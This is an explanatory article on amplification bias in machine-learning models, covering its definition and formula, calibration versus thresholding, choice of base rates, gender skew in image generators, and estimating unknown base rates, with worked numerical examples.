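# Amplification bias: when a model's outputs are more skewed than the base rates they should reflect

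## What amplification bias means

Amplification bias is a mismatch between how often a machine-learning model gives an answer and how often that answer is true in the population the model describes. Typically, the model gives an already common answer too often. Suppose 70 of 100 loan applicants repay, but a model run on each applicant predicts that 83 will. The model correctly predicts that most applicants will repay, but overstates their number by 13.

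The base rate, or prior, is how often an outcome occurs in the population of interest, before anyone knows anything about the individual case. The reference distribution is the set of base rates that an evaluator chooses to compare the model's outputs with, here 70% repayment and 30% default. The output distribution is how often the model gives each possible answer, here 83% repayment and 17% default. To measure it, the evaluator counts a loan model's answers over many applicants, or might count an image generator's outputs over a thousand repetitions of one request, such as a picture of a nurse.

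*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition most often cited in official documents. The glossary of this report, Special Publication 1270 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term "amplification bias" when the distribution of a model's predictions is "skewed in comparison to the prior distribution of the prediction target". The definition comes from *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018), a study of models that sort cases into two classes. Researchers more often call this "bias amplification".

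Leino and colleagues also supply a formula. Write 1 for "repays" and 0 for "defaults", h(x) for the model's answer about an applicant with characteristics x, and y for what the applicant in fact does. Then

B = E[h(x) − y]

where E stands for the average over the population. The average of a string of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so B is the predicted rate minus the true rate: 0.83 − 0.70 = 0.13. By convention the more common outcome gets the 1, and a positive B therefore means that the model has inflated the common answer. A negative B means that it gives the common answer too seldom. The NIST wording covers a skew in either direction, although the word "amplification" really suits only the first.

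A single model may be skewed because of an unlucky draw of training examples. Leino and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "systematic bias", for a training method whose models have a nonzero average B across many possible training sets.

### Two kinds of error that can cancel

The gap of 13 applicants is the balance of two opposite kinds of mistake. Here is one way the loan model could have arrived at it:

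| | Model predicts repayment | Model predicts default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant repays | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Applicant defaults | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

For the 79 applicants whom the model judges correctly, h(x) − y is zero. Each of the 17 false positives (predicted to repay, but defaulted) adds 1, and each of the 4 false negatives (predicted to default, but repaid) subtracts 1, so B = (17 − 4)/100 = 0.13. In general, B is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the total number of cases. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated exam scoring, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the predicted rate counts true positives and false positives, while the true rate counts true positives and false negatives. The true positives therefore cancel when the true rate is subtracted from the predicted rate.

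Both error figures here are shares of all cases. Most textbooks instead define the "false positive rate" as the share of actual defaulters whom the model passes, which in this table is 17 out of 30, or 57%. Leino and colleagues mention only the false positives when they explain the formula, so the formula is a safer guide than their explanation.

Because B is a difference, it can be zero even when the model misjudges many people. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from quantification, the branch of machine learning that counts how many cases fall in each class. A hypothetical classifier sees 1,500 cases, of which 1,000 are positive. It labels 170 positives as negative and 170 negatives as positive. These errors cancel out, so it still counts exactly 1,000 positives and B is zero, but 340 cases are wrong and accuracy is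 77%.

That balance holds only in that population. The classifier labels 83% of positive cases and 34% of negative cases as positive. If those rates stay fixed and 90% of cases are positive, it will label about 78% of all cases positive. If half are positive, it will label 58.5% positive. B therefore depends on the population as well as the model, so a value measured in one population may not hold in another. At 90%, this classifier understates the more common class, which shows that classifiers do not always exaggerate it.

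### From probabilities to answers

Many models produce a probability, and a rule then turns it into a single answer, called a hard prediction. The hard prediction is usually the answer with the highest probability. When there are only two possible answers, the rule is a threshold, the probability above which the answer is "yes".

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in the company's public machine-learning course, describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves the probabilities unchanged but halves the number of emails marked as spam, because only the first still qualifies. The lesson also warns against using 0.5 automatically when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when one class is much rarer.

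A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out true. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) write that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the disease. They distinguish several levels of calibration. The weakest requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. The strictest, which they regard as utopian, requires a correct risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics.

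A model can be well calibrated and still have a large B. Suppose the loan model gave 83 applicants a probability of about 80% and the other 17 a probability of about 24%. These probabilities match the table, where 66 of the 83 repaid (80%) and 4 of the 17 did (24%). The average probability over all 100 applicants is 70%, the same as the base rate. But with a threshold of 0.5, all 83 become "repays" and all 17 become "defaults". The thresholded predictions leave out the roughly 17 defaults expected among the 83 and only about 4 repayments expected among the 17, so they overstate the repayment rate.

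Poorly calibrated probabilities can also inflate the count. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. The models were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Poor calibration caused this surplus, whereas the surplus in the loan example came from applying a threshold to sound probabilities. Someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell which of the two causes is responsible.

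Instead of making a hard prediction, a program can sample, which means drawing an answer at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. With the loan model, sampling would return "repays" for about 70 applicants. Sampling matters most for language models, which generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. If a language model puts 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no", a program that always takes the more likely word will print "yes" every time, while a program that samples will print it about 70% of the time. Post-training, which uses example answers, preferences or rewards to turn a model trained only to predict text into an assistant, can shift these probabilities, so the same model may have different output distributions before and after it.

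### Overall amplification and association amplification

So far the comparison has concerned the population as a whole. Overall amplification means that the model gives the common answer more often than the reference distribution says it occurs. Association amplification means that the model links an answer to a group more strongly than the reference data do, whatever the overall rates. Either can occur without the other. Divide the 100 applicants into two groups of 50 and compare two further models:

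| | Group A | Group B | All 100 | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who repay | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 70 | 20 points |
| First model predicts | 46 (92%) | 36 (72%) | 82 | 20 points |
| Second model predicts | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) | 70 | 40 points |

The first model predicts good outcomes too often for every group but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged, so it shows only overall amplification. The second model gets the total exactly right, so B is zero, but it doubles the gap. An evaluator who computed only B would not detect this.

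Wang and colleagues measure the second kind by subtracting the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the model's predictions, which for the second model gives 40 − 20 = 20 points. They compare California students who are still learning English with students who are not, and the outcome is a high score on a science question. Since false positives minus false negatives gives the surplus within each group, the measure equals the surplus in one group minus the surplus in the other. It grows when the model wrongly gives high scores mainly to fluent speakers and misses good answers mainly from learners. The 2017 image studies that brought the phrase "bias amplification" into use concerned this sort of association, between gender and activity, although Leino and colleagues cite them as the source of their own, overall definition.

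### Inherited bias, class imbalance and a namesake

A model that reproduced the first row of the table exactly would still favour group A, because the data do, but it would not amplify the bias. In *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) count unequal predictions for different groups as amplification only where they depart from the rates in the training data. Removing amplification therefore reduces a model's bias only to the level of its data. People who disagree about what outcome would be fair can still use the concept, but a low amplification score does not show that a model is fair. For related problems, the NIST glossary uses "historical bias" to mean long-standing biases encoded in society and "inherited bias", in a narrow sense, to mean the errors that one machine-learning system passes to another that uses its output.

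*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares the probabilities that a language model for medical text gives a word when a sentence describes patients of different groups. It then compares those differences with word frequencies in real clinical notes, and classes a finding as "model-generated" rather than "data-inherited" when the two differ in direction. Because this test uses direction rather than size, a model that only enlarged a disparity in the notes would seem not to count, though it clearly would by the measure of Wang and colleagues. Amplification figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies share a definition.

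Class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, is a property of the data alone. It can lead to amplification, because ignoring a rare class adds little to the average error that a model is trained to minimise. But of two datasets that Leino and colleagues tested, the more imbalanced one produced far less amplification. On *smokers*, where the larger class made up 51.9% of cases, simple linear classifiers had an average B of 47.4 points, so they put nearly every case in a single class. On *micromass*, where the larger class made up 69%, B was only 0.68 points. The classes in *micromass* were easy to tell apart, and the classifiers were right 98.4% of the time.

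Statisticians who study cause and effect use "bias amplification" for something unrelated, which involves no comparison between a model's answers and base rates. They use "bias" to mean the error in an estimated treatment effect that arises when a hidden factor, a confounder, influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Analysts usually try to reduce this bias by adjusting for background variables, but Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, shows that some adjustments increase it. The main example is adjusting for an instrumental variable, roughly one that is associated with the treatment but not with the other factors behind the outcome. In a linear model with standardised variables, this adjustment multiplies any existing confounding bias by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the strength of the variable's effect on the treatment. At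 c = 0.8, the bias nearly triples. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) still uses the term this way, so a literature search for it will return both kinds of paper.

### Prediction bias, a close relative

Google's course teaches a check that looks almost the same as B. "Prediction bias" is the average of a model's predictions minus the average of the true labels. If 1% of emails are spam and a filter's average prediction is 20%, the filter has prediction bias. According to the course, a significant value means "there is a bug somewhere in your model". A later version of the lesson, *Klassifizierung* in its German edition, more mildly describes prediction bias as a quick check that can flag problems early. It lists possible causes including unrepresentative training samples, an oversimplified model, errors in the training software and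 uninformative input features.

Google averages probabilities to compute prediction bias, while Leino and colleagues average hard predictions to compute B. For the loan model with probabilities of 80% and 24%, prediction bias is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, while B is 0.13. Medical statisticians call the comparison of average probability with the true rate "mean calibration". Quantification researchers call counting hard predictions "classify and count" and averaging probabilities "probabilistic classify and count", as *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) explains.

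A nonzero B is harder to interpret as a fault than prediction bias is, because some of the gap can result from predicting as accurately as possible. With hard predictions, the loan model classifies 79 applicants correctly, whereas sampling would close the gap but classify only about 67 correctly. Leino and colleagues prove that in some settings any attempt to remove the gap reduces accuracy, so there is a dispute over whether that kind of amplification is an error or a reasonable choice.

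## Choosing the base rate to compare with

For the loan model, the true rate came from records of which applicants later repaid or defaulted. Many systems have no such records. When an image generator is asked for a picture of a surveyor, it shows a person who does not exist, so there is no true gender to check. The evaluator has to take a base rate from somewhere else, and that choice can determine whether the model seems to amplify or reduce a skew.

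A model's outputs can be compared with four main base rates. The first is the rates in the training data's labels. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses these rates when it defines amplification bias as a shift away from the proportions in the training data. The second is the rates in the labels of a test set, which contains examples that the developer kept out of training. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) compares image classifiers' predictions with test labels. Its training and test images come from the same distribution, so their rates are nearly the same, but a test set collected separately can have quite different rates. The third is rates in the world, taken from official statistics such as the share of women in each occupation that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes. The fourth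 is a target distribution that someone has declared desirable.

Suppose an image generator receives 1,000 requests for a photograph of a surveyor and shows a man in 700 of them. With invented figures for the references, the results are:

| Reference distribution | Men in the reference | Men in the outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images captioned "surveyor" | 60% | 70% | Amplifies the male majority by 10 points |
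| Test photographs, collected separately | 65% | 70% | Amplifies it by 5 points |
| Official statistics | 85% | 70% | Dampens it by 15 points |
| Target of equal numbers | 50% | 70% | Misses the target by 20 points; there is no majority to amplify |

All four results are correct. A developer who wants to know whether training added a skew needs the first row, and a publisher who wants pictures that match the makeup of the profession needs the third.

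The choice of target doesn't affect a comparison between a model's outputs and its training data. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as the difference between an observed proportion and an ideal one, then subtracts the bias of the data from the bias of the generated images. The ideal appears in both terms, so it cancels out. For the surveyors, (70 − ideal) − (60 − ideal) = 10 points.

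### The paradox in text-to-image generation

The training data seem like the natural reference for a model that learns by imitating them. A model that fits its data well should reproduce a skew without enlarging it, so amplification relative to the training data is puzzling. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, early image generators trained on public data from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images.

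For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 images with each of four short prompts, such as "A portrait photo of a/an [OCCUPATION]". As a reference they drew 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. Software then labelled the apparent gender of the people in both sets. For each occupation they computed

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. Each term measures the distance from an even split, so A is positive when the generated images are more lopsided. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The researchers left out occupations whose majority switched from one gender to the other. For version 1.4, the average over the remaining occupations and all four prompts was 12.57 points.

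But the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas 59.5% of the captions did, and people who write captions seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 30 of 100 training images of mechanics showed women, removing every caption that states a gender would leave about 10 women and 49 men. The share of women would fall from 30% to about 16% without any change to the model. In the real data for engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions stated a gender but 10% of those whose captions did not, the same share as in the generated images.

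Some words also meant different things in the training captions and the prompts. In the captions, "president" often referred to the head of a company or a club, while the prompt mostly produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions whose wording most resembled the prompts. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Average amplification, in points |
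|---|---|
| Short prompts against all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts against captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts against the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts against the most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions used as prompts, only those without gender words | 2.05 |

Choosing better-matched captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and using identical text removed about 95%. But the 0.68 figure understates amplification, because when a caption states a gender, the generated image matches the gender in the training image 98% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to amplify. The 2.05 figure is more informative, and it still differs from zero by more than chance would explain. With the best-matched captions, the remaining amplification varied widely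 by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

The right training-data base rate for a prompt is therefore the rate among captions that resemble it, including in the details they leave out. Using that rate explains much of the skew but does not remove it, since a user who types a short request for an engineer still gets an image of a woman only 10% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues therefore distinguish comparing outputs with the training data, which shows whether the model reflects its data, from comparing them with real-world statistics, which shows how well the data and the model together reflect reality.

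### Later attempts to compare models with their data

Zhang and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using no prompts. They trained generators on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes, then compared how often each attribute appeared in the training photographs and in the generated images. For clear-cut attributes, the average shift was as low as 0.71 points for the celebrity photographs and 0.98 for the clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, the lowest averages were 3.25 and 4.73 points. These figures count shifts in either direction, so not all of the shift is amplification. The results are consistent with image generators mostly reproducing the proportions in their training data, at least without text prompts.

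Some of the larger shifts may come from the labelling software. If many faces lie close to the software's threshold for an attribute, a slight change in the images changes many of their labels. Zhang and colleagues limited such errors by running the same software on the real and generated images, a sensible precaution in any comparison of this kind.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the reference more completely in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelling the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a 400-million-image version of LAION. For thousands of words for kinds of people, they compared the share of women in training images with the gender skew of models trained on this or similar data. A straight line fitted to the training shares accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the skew of Stable Diffusion and of CLIP, a model that matches images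 with text. This shows that the data matter a great deal, but it does not measure amplification, because a straight line would fit perfectly even if a model doubled every imbalance in its data.

Even when the base rate is known exactly, whether a model amplifies bias can depend on the settings used to generate its outputs. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on datasets with a built-in bias of known strength, such as handwritten digits that usually appeared on a particular background colour. They then varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely an image follows the request. The same trained model produced images that were less biased than the data at low values and more biased at high values. For Stable Diffusion, they did not try to estimate the training-data rate, because captions and prompts differ, and reported only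 how the skew changed with the settings.

### Official statistics and three models of representation

Comparing outputs with real-world figures avoids the problem of captions. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations, collected in July 2013, with BLS figures. For an occupation in which half the workers were women, the study's statistical model predicted about 45% women in the images. The study also found some evidence that the results exaggerated existing gender majorities.

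Kay and colleagues describe three ways to design image search results, which later researchers call the reality, stereotype and balanced models. Under the reality model, a job with 20% women has about 20% women in its search pictures. Under the stereotype model it has fewer, perhaps 10%, while a job with 80% women might have 90%. Under the balanced model both have 50%. In the terms used here, the reality model uses official statistics as the reference, the balanced model uses a declared target, and the stereotype model is amplification. Kay and colleagues don't recommend any of the three, but they point out that people rated stereotypical results more highly, so a designer who wants both satisfied users and equal representation may have to give up some of one to get the other.

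van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, an audit of workers described by language models, extend the scheme to five patterns. They keep reality and stereotype exaggeration, and add stereotype reduction and the uniform over- or underrepresentation of a group across all jobs. The additions help with the figure from the image search study. A drop from 50% to 45% cannot be exaggeration, because an evenly split job has no majority to exaggerate, so it counts as underrepresentation.

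van der Linden and colleagues also warn that BLS data are "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". The share of women in a trade reflects who trained for it, who applied and whom employers hired, possibly unfairly. A generator that reproduces the share is accurate, but whether it should aim for accuracy is a separate question.

Even when official statistics are used only to describe the workforce, someone has to match the word in the prompt to an occupational category. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion with BLS figures for 20 occupations. On average, the versions showed women 20 to 31 percentage points less often than the BLS figures would imply. One prompt asked for a "cleaner", but the BLS has no single category for cleaners. Women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and about 89% of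 maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%.

The four versions showed women in 8–20% of their pictures of cleaners. This amplifies the male majority among janitors by 9 to 21 percentage points but reverses the large female majority among housekeepers. Women are underrepresented in both comparisons, but only the first shows amplification in the strict sense. "Scientist" has a similar problem because the official category is 48% women but includes physicists, who are about 20% women, and psychologists, who are about 75% women.

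Some occupations have no published base rate. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated images, includes 67 occupations, and the image generator Midjourney depicted a woman for 11 of them. Seven of these have a female majority in the 2025 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and one, newscaster, has a male majority. The other three (model, florist and cheerleader) have no published share. An evaluator who drops these occupations should say so, because the average then covers only those that the statistics office reports. The figures are also specific to one country and year, so US data may be a poor reference for a product used elsewhere.

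Comparing a model's outputs with real-world statistics also can't show where a skew came from. Roos and colleagues note that earlier studies compared Stable Diffusion's images with such statistics, which leaves open whether the model amplified a bias in its training data or merely copied it. A developer needs to know which it was in order to decide whether to change the data or the model.

### When the data do not explain the output

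Sometimes a model's associations seem to be the opposite of those in its training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* used 98 sentences from hospital notes and found 32 statistically significant differences between the model's word probabilities for white men and those for other groups. Of these, 21 (66%) were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes, including 12 of 15 for Black patients, 6 of 8 for Hispanic patients and 3 of 9 for Asian patients.

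The word "refused", for example, appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Copying word frequencies cannot explain this reversal. The audit concludes that most of the bias arises within the model, and that rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to remove it.

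The evidence for that broader conclusion is weaker. If the model's differences had nothing to do with the word frequencies, about 16 of the 32 would contradict them by chance, and 21 is not far above that. The result is better evidence that overall word frequencies are a poor guide to this model's behaviour than that the model systematically reverses them. The audit acknowledges that it counted words across all the notes rather than only in contexts like the test sentences. This resembles the caption problem in image generation, where an apparent gap shrank once the contexts matched.

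The reference frequencies look fragile. The audit reports them by race alone, although it tested the model on combinations of race and gender. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000, which suggests that the sample held only about 2,400 words. If so, "agitated" appeared once in the notes about Hispanic patients, a rate of 4.17 against 4.38 for white patients. The model gave the word a higher probability for Hispanic men, so this counts as a contradiction, but a second appearance would have made it an agreement. Evaluators should therefore report the counts behind a base rate as well as the rate.

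### Estimating an unknown base rate

People often use a model in a population whose base rate nobody has measured. For example, a bank might install a fraud filter developed by another bank without knowing how common fraud is among its own customers. The filter misses some frauds and flags some honest payments, so counting the flagged cases is not enough to estimate the base rate. If the bank knows the filter's error rates from earlier tests, it can correct the count.

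Let p be the unknown base rate, TPR the true positive rate (the share of frauds that the filter flags) and FPR the false positive rate in the textbook sense, here the share of honest payments flagged. The flagged cases are a mixture of frauds and honest payments:

flagged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the adjusted count:

p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the filter flags 24% of a sample of suspicious payments, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Then the estimated share of fraudulent payments is p = (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. To check, take 1,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. The filter flags 160 of the fraudulent payments and 80 of the 800 honest ones, 240 in all. The bank can use 20% as its reference. The filter's 24% is 4 percentage points too high, so it understates the share of honest payments, the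 more common outcome.

The method assumes that both error rates are the same in the new population as in the old one. This is reasonable if only the mix of fraudulent and honest payments has changed. It fails if the payments themselves look different, perhaps because the new bank's customers travel more and their honest purchases look suspicious more often. If the false positive rate at the new bank is 0.15, a flagged rate of 24% corresponds to a base rate of about 14%, but the bank would calculate 20% if it still used 0.10. It could not detect this error from the flagged rate alone. Changing the filter's threshold also changes both error rates, so the bank would have to measure them again.

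The adjusted count is also unstable when the model barely separates the two classes. With rates of 0.8 and 0.1, an error of one point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by about 1.4 points. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the same error moves it by 10 points. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the flagged rate is the same whatever the base rate is.

The formula can give an impossible base rate. If the filter with rates of 0.8 and 0.1 flagged only 7% of payments, the result would be about −4%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it is a sign that the old error rates no longer apply. Replacing the negative number with zero would hide that problem.

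The safest check is to investigate a random sample of the new cases by hand. If the base rate is near 20%, a sample of 200 estimates it to within about 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same sample can be used to test roughly whether the old error rates still hold, but it would contain only about 40 frauds, too few to detect anything but a large change in the true positive rate.

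## Choosing which model output to count

After choosing a reference distribution, an evaluator has to decide which of the model's outputs to compare with it. If the model produces probabilities, the evaluator can average them, sample one answer for each case, or count the hard predictions. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

Suppose a calibrated loan model gives five applicants an 80% probability of repaying and another five a 60% probability. Four applicants in the first group repay, and three in the second group do.

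| Stated probability | Applicants | Actually repay | Sum of probabilities | "Repays" when sampling, on average | "Repays" as hard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

The average probability and the sampled answers both give the base rate of 70%. The hard predictions give 100%.

The average of calibrated probabilities always equals the base rate. Write q for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. For a calibrated model, the average outcome among cases with the same q, written E[y | q], equals q. Averaging both sides over all cases gives

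E[q] = E[E[y | q]] = E[y]

and E[y] is the base rate. A sampled answer is 1 with probability q, so sampled answers also average E[q]. Any single round of sampling will scatter around that figure. With the ten applicants it would typically miss 7 by one or two, and with 1,000 applicants in the same proportions by about 1.4 percentage points.

Hard predictions have no such guarantee. Each time the rule turns a probability q into "yes", it adds 1 − q to the count, and each time it turns one into "no", it removes q. Here it adds 0.2 five times and 0.4 five times, producing the surplus of 3. This rounding usually favors the majority, but not always. If the model gave five applicants 100% and the other five 40%, the average would still be 70%, but only 50% of the hard predictions would be "repays", 20 percentage points too low.

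Top predictions favor the majority most when nothing distinguishes one case from another. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine pictures of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with no clue to who is which. The most accurate classifier labels all of them nurses, while a model that samples from its probabilities labels two thirds of them nurses. With sampling, if the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the model's probabilities and the true ones is at most δ, the distribution of labels is also within δ of the true one. Top predictions have no such bound. If the true split were 51 nurses to 49 doctors, an error of two points could change every top prediction from "nurse" to "doctor".

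### Why the average needs fresh cases

Some models match the base rate on average without being calibrated case by case. Actuaries call the average match the balance property, and they want it because it makes an insurance model's total prices equal the total losses it was fitted to. Wüthrich (2026) explains in *The Balance Property* that a large family of standard statistical models has this property automatically.

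Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, belongs to that family. Its training looks for the settings that make the observed outcomes most probable. One of these settings is a constant that raises or lowers all the probabilities together. At the best value of the constant, the slope of the training objective is zero, which works out to

Σ(q − y) = 0

The probabilities therefore add up to the number of positive outcomes, whatever process produced the data.

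This holds only for the training data, so comparing the average probability with the base rate there tests almost nothing. The evaluator needs new cases. Even then, a model that gave every applicant 70% would pass the comparison. Google's course recommends sorting cases into buckets by predicted probability and comparing the average prediction with the observed rate in each. In its example, the predictions are poor for only part of the range, which an overall average could hide.

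### The gap for the best possible classifier

Leino and colleagues calculate how far hard predictions overstate the majority when the model makes the best possible use of its evidence. They do this for an idealised case in which each measurement follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each class, has the same spread in both classes, and is independent of the other measurements within a class.

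The best classifier then combines all the measurements into one score, which is also normally distributed. Let D be the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations. With only one measurement, D is the difference between the class averages divided by the standard deviation. Two independent measurements that each separate the classes by one standard deviation give D = √2, or about 1.4.

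Let p be the majority's share of the population. Put the minority's average score at −D/2 and the majority's at D/2, with a standard deviation of 1. The derivation then takes five steps:

1. A score of x is e^(Dx) times as likely in the majority class as in the minority class. This is the ratio of the two bell curves at x.
2. Before anyone sees the score, the odds in favour of the majority are p/(1 − p). After seeing it, they are e^(Dx) × p/(1 − p).
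3. The most accurate rule is to answer "majority" when these odds exceed 1. That happens when x is greater than β = −(1/D) × ln[p/(1 − p)].
4. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The rule answers "majority" for a share 1 − Φ(β − D/2) of majority cases and 1 − Φ(β + D/2) of minority cases.
5. Weighting these shares by the class sizes and subtracting the true rate p gives the gap:

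B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2)

This is Leino and colleagues' Proposition 1. For p = 0.70 it gives the following results, with the errors as shares of all cases:

| D | Cases assigned to the majority | Gap B | Minority cases labelled "majority" | Majority cases labelled "minority" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 26 points | 27.8% | 1.8% | 70% |
| 1 | 83% | 13 points | 19.1% | 6.2% | 75% |
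| 2 | 73% | 3 points | 8.5% | 5.4% | 86% |
| 3 | 71% | 1 point | 3.4% | 2.6% | 94% |

When the evidence is weak, a typical score hardly changes the initial odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the majority. At D = 0.5, a case needs a score below −1.69 to be labelled "minority", but the average minority case scores −0.25 and only 7% of minority cases score low enough. At D = 3, the threshold is −0.28, close to the midpoint between the classes. The gap closes because both kinds of error become rare and nearly equal in number.

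If p = 0.5, the logarithm in step 3 is zero and the threshold lies at the midpoint. The two kinds of error are then equally common, so the gap is zero for every D. The predictions may still be poor. At D = 0.5, for example, 40% of them are wrong.

The gap can be very large even when the population is close to evenly split. With p = 0.55 and D = 0.1, the best classifier assigns 98% of cases to the majority, 43 points more than its true share. In a population that is already 95% majority, the gap can't exceed 5 points. Comparing B across tasks can therefore mislead unless their base rates are compared too.

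Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, uses the same pair of bell curves to study what happens when the base rate changes but the classifier does not. He points out that every fixed classifier happens to count correctly at one base rate, which is about 88% for the classifier in the D = 1 row. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that counting hard predictions rarely gives an unbiased estimate of a base rate.

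### Checking the formula on real data

Leino and colleagues tested the proposition on four public datasets with Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that assumes independent, normally distributed measurements. Putting their values of p and D into the formula gives the predictions in the fourth column:

| Dataset | p | D | Gap from the formula | Measured gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 75.6% |
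| Pima diabetes | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 79.9% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 0.63 | 1.81 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 94.2% |
| Banknote | 0.56 | 1.87 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 84.1% |

All four classifiers overstated the majority, and the two datasets with the largest predicted gaps also had the largest measured ones. But the formula puts the breast cancer and banknote gaps in the wrong order. It also implies an accuracy of about 83% on the breast cancer data, where the classifier reached 94%, so normal distributions with that D fit the data poorly.

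On drug consumption, always giving the majority answer would have been right 78% of the time, more often than the classifier was. The classifier was therefore not the best possible, and its gap of 0.12 may partly reflect a poor fit.

Leino and colleagues call their assumptions strong and claim only that the results hold qualitatively on data that roughly fit those assumptions. They chose these datasets because they roughly fit and because naive Bayes outperformed logistic regression on them. Under the assumptions, the best classifier overstates the majority unless p = 0.5. On other distributions it can understate the majority, as happened with the model that gave half its applicants 100% and half 40%.

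### Several counts from one text classifier

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared several ways of counting the outputs of a single system. The system estimates the probability that a sentence from a news article or party manifesto appeals to each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. Experts had labelled the 14,569 test sentences, and on average each value was present in only about 3% of them, so "absent" was the majority answer.

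| Output counted | Value mentions found, compared with the experts |
|---|---|
| Hard predictions, threshold of 0.5 | 39% too few |
| Hard predictions, threshold tuned for the benchmark score | 28% too many |
| Hard predictions, thresholds matched to the labelled share | 1% too many |
| Average of the raw probabilities | 14% too many |
| Average of the recalibrated probabilities | Correct |

The default threshold overstated the majority, as in the idealised model, while the tuned threshold understated it. The benchmark score, macro-F1, gives no credit for correctly leaving a sentence unlabelled, so labelling a rare value generously raises the score. The tuned and matched thresholds had almost identical scores, 0.335 and 0.336. Their counts differed by more than a quarter, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that a model's totals are right.

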